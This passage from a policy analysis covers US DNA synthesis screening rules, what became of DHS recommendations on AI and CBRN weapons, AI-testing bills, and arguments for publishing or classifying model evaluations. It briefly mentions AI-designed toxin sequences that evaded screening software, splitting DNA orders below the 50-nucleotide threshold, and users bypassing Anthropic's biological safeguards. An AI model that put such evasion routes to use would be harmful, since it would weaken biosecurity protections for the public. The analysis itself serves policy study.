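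Signs of renewed interest had appeared by August 2026. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to a person familiar with the meetings. Politico had reported that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

### DNA screening from 2024 to 2026

The screening framework for synthetic DNA and RNA, which section 4.4(b) of Biden's order had called for, survived the revocation. The White House issued it on 29 April 2024, the same day as the DHS fact sheet.

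The framework was voluntary for sellers but binding on buyers with federal life-sciences funding, so official descriptions of it differ. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) recommends that sellers screen purchases, while *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, describes requirements.

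The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said that federally funded researchers would probably have to check their suppliers' compliance from 26 April 2025. Trump intervened soon after this duty on buyers began, signing an order on the safety of biological research on 5 May.

The order, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, gave the White House science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. Trump asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and for penalties to enforce it. The instruction to revise or replace the framework is good evidence that it had survived the January revocation, since there would have been little reason to replace a lapsed policy.

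Trump's AI Action Plan, which his January order had required within 180 days, also supported gene synthesis screening in July 2025. The plan highlights screening as a critical safeguard, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from AEI, a Washington think tank. The White House official who replied to the Washington Post cited the plan as part of more than a year's work on biological risks.

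The August deadline passed without a new framework. ASPR said on its website that agencies would revise or replace the old one, and that it would provide an update when the new version was available. This was awkward for suppliers, because the old framework still contained future deadlines even though the president had ordered officials to replace it.

One of those deadlines was 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks beforehand, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

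The change was meant to address the problem DHS had raised with AI-created sequences. In October 2025, according to the Inquirer's story, Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening systems failed to catch. The researchers then patched the gaps. Their work supports DHS's warning about screening, although a digital design that evades the software may not work as a toxin.

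### The replacement policy

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The fullest account of its terms is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats and campaigns for wider screening. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from the journal *Science*. Full enforcement should therefore begin around 11 October 2027.

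Under the new policy, a university biologist with a federal grant can order a gene only from a certified supplier. The supplier must confirm her identity and screen any order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. If the software flags the order, the company that operates the software reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve and keep its records for at least eight years.

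The biologist might instead use a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in her own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except during limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but did not require them to block jobs.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Her violation can also count against her university. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, so an institution that falsely claims to comply could face legal action.

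These terms support part of the White House's reply in August. The new policy is stricter than Biden's, under which suppliers largely certified their own compliance. But the staff cuts may still have done harm, since a larger team might have finished the policy sooner. Researchers and suppliers waited 18 months for rules that Trump had asked for within three months.

NIST now has most of the technical work. It must write the screening standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, verify the software and red-team both screeners and suppliers. Biden's order had assigned stress-testing the system to DHS. NIST was partly prepared for this role, since its programme page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was still live and was updated in August 2026. But its duties under the policy depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* it was uncertain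 whether the money would arrive.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried about the 50-nucleotide minimum, because an attacker could buy shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, agree that new assembly techniques make gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening, so their criticism of screening is somewhat more credible. They also warn that AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves, may make many current screening methods inadequate.

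Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the policy's reach, and argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may give foreign suppliers a reason to screen. That incentive will be weaker for a supplier whose customers have no federal funding.

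The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover buyers without federal money, so a private laboratory can still use a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone because running two systems could be more trouble, but they are not required to.

Trump had tried to address this gap in his May 2025 order. He gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, including DNA screening, and to propose legislation if they lacked the necessary powers. The new policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this.

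Congress could close the gap. AEI describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every supplier selling to American customers to carry out screening, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine House and Senate bills into one law, and reports that major American DNA companies support legislation covering the whole market. These companies already pay for screening and compete with others that do not, so a legal requirement would help their business as well as improve security.

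### What happened to the DHS recommendations

The table compares the main DHS recommendations with policy up to November 2026. "Untraced" means that no federal policy described in this section is known to contain the measure, though an agency may have adopted it in its own guidance.

| DHS recommendation | Closest later development | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for testing models before release | Voluntary government testing under Trump's 2026 order | Replaced |
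| Hazard reports from developers after release | None | Untraced |
| Know-your-customer checks | Required of DNA suppliers to federally funded buyers | Adopted in part |
| Stricter access to biological design tools | Some companies limit access to their own general models | Left to companies |
| Oversight of cloud laboratories | None | Untraced |
| Protection of sensitive training data | None | Untraced |
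| Granular release and protection of model weights | None | Untraced |
| Common guidance on classification | None | Untraced |
| Safe harbour for people who report hazards | Stricter penalties for research violations | Untraced |
| Official to oversee the move from digital design to physical work | Official responsible for high-risk research | Replaced in part |

None of these developments is good evidence that DHS influenced Trump's policy. Biden's order already included DNA screening before DHS wrote its report, and the White House has attributed its own work to the Action Plan. Officials who had never read the DHS report could have chosen the same measures after consulting the same experts.

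The Inquirer reports that the administration came to favour model testing again in the spring of 2026, after new models proved able to hack into computer networks. Officials then accepted the kind of government oversight before release that they had earlier rejected. DHS had not emphasised hacking as a reason for testing. Callahan had not wanted the government to red-team private models itself, so Trump's policy is more interventionist than hers in this respect.

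The know-your-customer rule also only partly matches what DHS wanted, which was checks on people using sensitive databases and closer oversight of access to cloud laboratories. The new policy covers people buying synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Someone with a dangerous biological design may still face a check, since building it usually requires DNA. But a chemical weapon requires no DNA, so the policy doesn't address that half of DHS's concern.

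Leading American developers have set some access limits themselves, blocking risky biological questions and offering their more capable systems only to trusted partners, according to the Inquirer's story. Researchers complained that Anthropic's restrictions were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026. OpenAI said in July that its tests of leading Chinese models, which are freely available, suggested that they lacked the same protections. OpenAI competes with the models' developers, so independent tests would be more convincing. If OpenAI is right, a determined user can avoid the American limits by using a Chinese model.

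The safe harbour may now be harder to introduce. In July 2026 the government issued a policy on gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or transmissible. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy covers research that seeks or achieves one of the listed dangerous outcomes. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding for up to five years.

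A researcher who creates a hazard by accident might therefore fear that reporting it would harm the whole university. The July policy requires reporting, and officials may treat prompt disclosure leniently, but a clear promise of protection would reassure researchers more.

The same policy partly addresses two other DHS concerns. It requires institutions to designate an official to review high-risk research, and that person could also watch for dangerous AI-generated designs before anyone makes them. It also relies less on lists of known pathogens, because institutions must now consider whether work on any biological agent could have one of the dangerous outcomes. That review could catch a new agent that is on no list. Both requirements apply mainly to institutions with federal life-sciences funding.

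Cloud laboratories have received less attention. The new DNA policy may help indirectly if a laboratory buys its DNA from a certified supplier, but the supplier would check the laboratory and might know nothing about the remote customer it is working for. Monrad and colleagues announced in November 2026 that Sentinel Bio was starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies.

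## The debate since 2025 over who should see the evidence

DHS published its findings on AI and CBRN weapons, while DOE kept its nuclear work classified. Officials and members of Congress have since had to decide whether to publish newer evidence or keep it secret, and some of that evidence concerns far more capable models. There is little sign that they treated the two reports as a precedent.

Mayorkas wrote, in a passage that MeriTalk quoted, that the DHS report should "guide potential interagency follow-on policy and implementation efforts". He was presumably thinking of its recommendations, so an official could have followed them closely without dividing the subject the way the two departments did.

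### Traces of the two reports

Two documents that had good reason to mention the reports do not. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on AI and biosecurity, updated in November 2026, covers many of the same topics for members of Congress, including cloud laboratories and DNA screening, but names neither report. The House Committee on Homeland Security, in *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), recommended a bill that would have DHS assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year, including any use to develop CBRN weapons. The committee did not mention that DHS had already written about AI and these weapons. It stated that the bill duplicates no known programme, which is fair, since DHS had produced a single report rather than annual assessments.

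*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with quotations from Trump's AI Action Plan and a 2025 commission on biotechnology. This suggests that these documents now carry authority in Washington, though the opening quotations don't show which sources the paper relies on.

Biden's order influenced later policy more clearly than the reports did. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security traces the plan's rule on buying DNA with federal money to Trump's May 2025 order and, before that, to Biden's. Later bills on testing AI models also contain the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biden had set out the rule and the threshold before DHS wrote its report.

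Other proposals resemble the DHS report but show no sign of drawing on it. In December 2024, five senators introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office for AI-related CBRN and cyber threats. Sen. Maggie Hassan's office says in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the senators based the bill on their own earlier framework. By 2026, bills often mentioned CBRN weapons. One bill before Congress that year defines an AI security risk partly as the potential to "substantially facilitate" their development.

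*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening, which is nearly the same list that DHS had covered. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser when DHS delivered its report, so she very probably knew it. People like her may have used some of its ideas in later work without citing it, and other agency papers may cite it directly. On present evidence, though, the reports had little direct influence.

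### Bills to inform Congress

Several proposals and practices since 2025 deal with who should receive evidence about dangerous AI capabilities. They differ mainly in what they would give the public.

| Arrangement | Who receives the evidence | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on terrorists' use of generative AI (2025) | DHS and six congressional committees | Unclassified part of a yearly assessment |
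| Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill on AI testing (2025) | DOE, the developer of the tested model, and Congress | No public version required |
| ATOMIC Act, a House bill on nuclear risks (2026) | DOE and Congress | No public version announced |
| Testing under Trump's June 2026 order | Security agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No public version required |
| OpenAI's biology briefings (2025–2026) | The White House and several agencies | Company announcements and press accounts |

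The House bill on terrorism comes closest to what DHS did in 2024, because it calls for an unclassified assessment with an optional classified annex. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since Congress has long used that format for reports on security subjects unrelated to AI.

The public part could contain little, because it could not include anything exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemptions cover trade secrets and confidential business information, so test results supplied by a company in confidence would probably stay out. Under the bill, DHS would also analyse incidents from the previous calendar year, whereas in its 2024 report it had looked ahead to what models might make possible. If officials knew of no terrorist who had tried to use AI for a weapon, DHS would have little to analyse, however capable the latest models were.

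The Congressional Budget Office expected U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) to cost less than $500,000 over 2026 to 2030. That might pay for analysts to compile what agencies already know, but is unlikely to pay for testing models. The committee's explanation of why the country needs the bill is mostly about propaganda, and the hearing behind it was about online recruitment, so CBRN weapons were not its main concern. The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to none in September 2025. The bill reached the Senate on 20 November, the last action listed on a tracking site.

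Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to get evidence from tests. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a DOE testing programme before releasing those models, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

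DOE would run classified tests and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, it would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that summarizes and analyzes the test results, and it would update the plan at least yearly. The bill does not require DOE to classify the plan, so the department or Congress could publish it.

In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would set up a similar programme for nuclear risks alone. Jacobs's office says in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) that the act would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret News (2026) reported that it could also cover developers based on the computing power they had used.

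The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes cases where a model generates restricted data about nuclear weapons or likely helps with an unlawful nuclear weapon, according to Deseret News. DOE could hardly publish a full account of an incident involving restricted data, because the account would disclose that data.

Judging by its language, the ATOMIC Act probably derives from the Senate bill rather than the DOE nuclear report. Both bills would create a seven-year "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" evaluation programme and test models against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They also call for containment protocols and mitigation strategies. Jacobs and Maloy seem to have narrowed Hawley and Blumenthal's idea to nuclear weapons.

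Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest companies would in effect test smaller ones too, since many train their models on the larger companies' systems. Congress might learn from such tests roughly what knowledge the smaller companies' models contain, but it would learn little about those models' safeguards, because a developer can copy another model's knowledge without copying its refusals.

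Funding could be a problem for any DOE programme. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress restricted funding for AI research within NNSA, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI policy. Outside programmes can use NNSA's resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with its nuclear security work. A testing programme that relied on NNSA's specialists might therefore need its own budget.

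Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, who was also to receive companies' reports under Biden's order. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed any law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

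### The unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his order on testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Unlike Biden's order, Trump's does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

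Evidence on biology and chemistry reaches the government by another route. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the process began under Biden.

Trump's order also called for a framework of rules for voluntary testing. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. The administration therefore chose to withhold rules it could have published,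 which is harder to justify than keeping the tests secret.

This secrecy creates problems for companies as well as the public. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company outside the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. Tucker (2026) observed in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, even though many details were confidential.

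People who had attended or heard about the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether it extends to biological risks.

The framework excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios reported in 2024 that many national security officials were worried about those models when the DHS report came out. Officials will therefore get no early evidence through this framework about the models that are hardest to control after release. Independent scientists can test open models once they are released, so the public could learn more about the dangers of open models than of closed ones.

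### OpenAI's private briefings

OpenAI has also informed officials directly about biological risks. In July 2025, it hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss AI and biological defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI briefed the White House and other agencies in 2026, but it relied on one unnamed person and did not describe any test results.

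Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported that OpenAI said in May that it had briefed the White House and several agencies on its plans for GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model it offers to selected users. OpenAI said this "on background", meaning reporters could use the information without naming the person who gave it. These briefings may or may not be some of the same ones.

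The public received a product announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, in which OpenAI argued that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage. That aim is reasonable, but OpenAI is telling agencies about a danger while offering them a tool to reduce it. The company may be right about both, but officials still need a way to check its evidence, and they have fewer biosecurity specialists to do so than in 2024.

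In a passage that Axios quoted, the DHS report called it "vital to encourage continued interaction among industry, government, and academia". But the published accounts of the 2026 briefings mention only the company and government officials.

### Reasons to keep evidence restricted

Attackers can read public reports too. The Inquirer's story cites a RAND report that found attackers had a significant advantage in biology, because they can try repeatedly while the authorities have to stop every attempt. If that is right, releasing even a small amount of useful detail could do harm, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

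But policymakers can make many decisions without that sort of detail, and DHS judged its own findings safe to publish.

An agency can safely announce that no model gave meaningful help with a weapon, but announcing that one did would show attackers which model to use. If the agency published only reassuring results, people would soon take silence about a new model as a warning. To avoid this, it would have to publish the same kind of statement on a fixed schedule whatever it found, which would limit how specific the statements could be.

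Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Callahan told FedScoop that developers wanted to do well on these risks but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". A company is more likely to admit this in a private meeting than in a document that its investors and competitors can read. As long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. Trump's order allows for nondisclosure requirements when companies give the government access to their models, and Jacobs and Maloy promised to protect trade secrets.

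Hawley and Blumenthal would instead compel companies to cooperate. A government that can fine a company $1 million a day has less need to promise confidentiality in return for cooperation. But officials might get only what they knew to ask for, and miss a doubt that a researcher would have raised in conversation. That risk is a good reason to keep early discussions and raw results confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the final judgement on a model already in wide use.

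Companies sometimes publish unflattering evidence themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards and regional access limits. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. The report let the public examine some evidence, but Anthropic chose what to include.

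Anthropic has also proposed making disclosure a legal duty. Its June 2026 policy framework would require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The company apparently thinks developers can still test honestly if they have to publish their findings, though it would have a say in how detailed those findings were.

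### Reasons to publish

Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes. The National Academies, for example, was able to criticize the early chatbot experiment with students because it was public. Far fewer people can read a classified test, and those people may share its designers' assumptions.

People burdened by a policy also have an interest in the evidence behind it. The Inquirer reports that many scientists fear tighter rules will hamper useful research. Maloy told Deseret News that she wanted to get AI regulation right without overdoing it. A classified finding would help her decide, but she could not use it in open debate or show it to a laboratory that disputed the need for a rule.

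A government can lose track of secret evidence more easily than public evidence. A scientist who had worked on biotechnology under both Trump and Biden told the Washington Post that every change of administration breaks some continuity, and that the latest was especially disruptive for biosecurity. Classified files remain when staff leave, but new staff can use them only if they know the files exist and have clearance to read them. DHS's report is public, but outsiders cannot tell whether DOE finished its own.

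Secrecy also makes it harder to hold officials to their own plans. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Officials could respond to a secret trigger, but outsiders would not know if they had ignored it. Trump's order classifies the threshold for designating a model, so the public cannot check whether officials apply it.

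Some defences work better if people know about them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the ability to trace a biological attack as a deterrent. It can deter only attackers who believe investigators will find them, so a government that hid all evidence of this ability would weaken the deterrent.

David Relman, a Stanford professor who worked on pandemic response in Biden's White House, told the Washington Post that he saw a "massive collective-action problem". Private briefings can do little to solve that problem if they leave out the people who need to act. A DNA supplier, for example, cannot look for a new kind of dangerous order unless someone describes it to them.

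Publishing a report does not guarantee that officials will respond to it. Later policymakers appear to have made little use of the one DHS published. A private briefing for the right official might sometimes achieve more than a public report that few officials read. But Congress and the public would then depend on that official to understand the evidence, act on it and remain in the job the following year.

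### Partial disclosure

A separate summary written for the public would be safer than a redacted report, because AI systems can sometimes work out what a redaction hides. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill on protecting AI systems from foreign theft, calls for a public version, a fuller unclassified version for people such as company security staff, and an optional classified annex. The fuller unclassified version could be especially useful in biology, where DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories need more information than the public does but their staff rarely hold clearances.

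Agencies could also publish their methods while withholding the dangerous items. If DOE tested a model on 400 secret questions, for example, it could still disclose how many specialists wrote them, whether the graders knew which model produced each answer, how often the graders disagreed, and what result would have counted as a failure. Readers could then judge whether the test was careful, though not whether the questions were hard enough.

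Outside reviewers with security clearances could judge that. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill calls for classified third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations", where feasible. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, lists "independent verification organization" among the terms that a separate draft bill would define.

Independent reviewers may be hard to find. Buntz reports that the three national laboratories that specialise in nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, already use OpenAI's models. Under the ATOMIC Act, DOE's laboratories would test such models for danger. Being a customer does not disqualify a laboratory, and working with a model may help its staff find faults. But the reviewers would need to disclose these ties, and the public would have more reason to trust them if they could publish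 a short opinion of their own, from which officials could remove only classified facts.

Delaying disclosure works when someone can fix the problem first. Microsoft's researchers had patched the gaps in DNA screening by the time they described them, so other scientists could check the findings and attackers had less to gain. Delay would not work for a danger with no practical remedy, such as an open model that gave real help with a weapon, because people would already have copies.

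Governments and companies could also agree on what to report before anything goes wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies define which events count as incidents, notify a government agency promptly when one occurs, and improve their safeguards afterwards. The definitions could be public even if the details of each incident were not. An agency could publish a yearly count of incidents in each category, although a low count might only mean that companies were failing to notice or report incidents.
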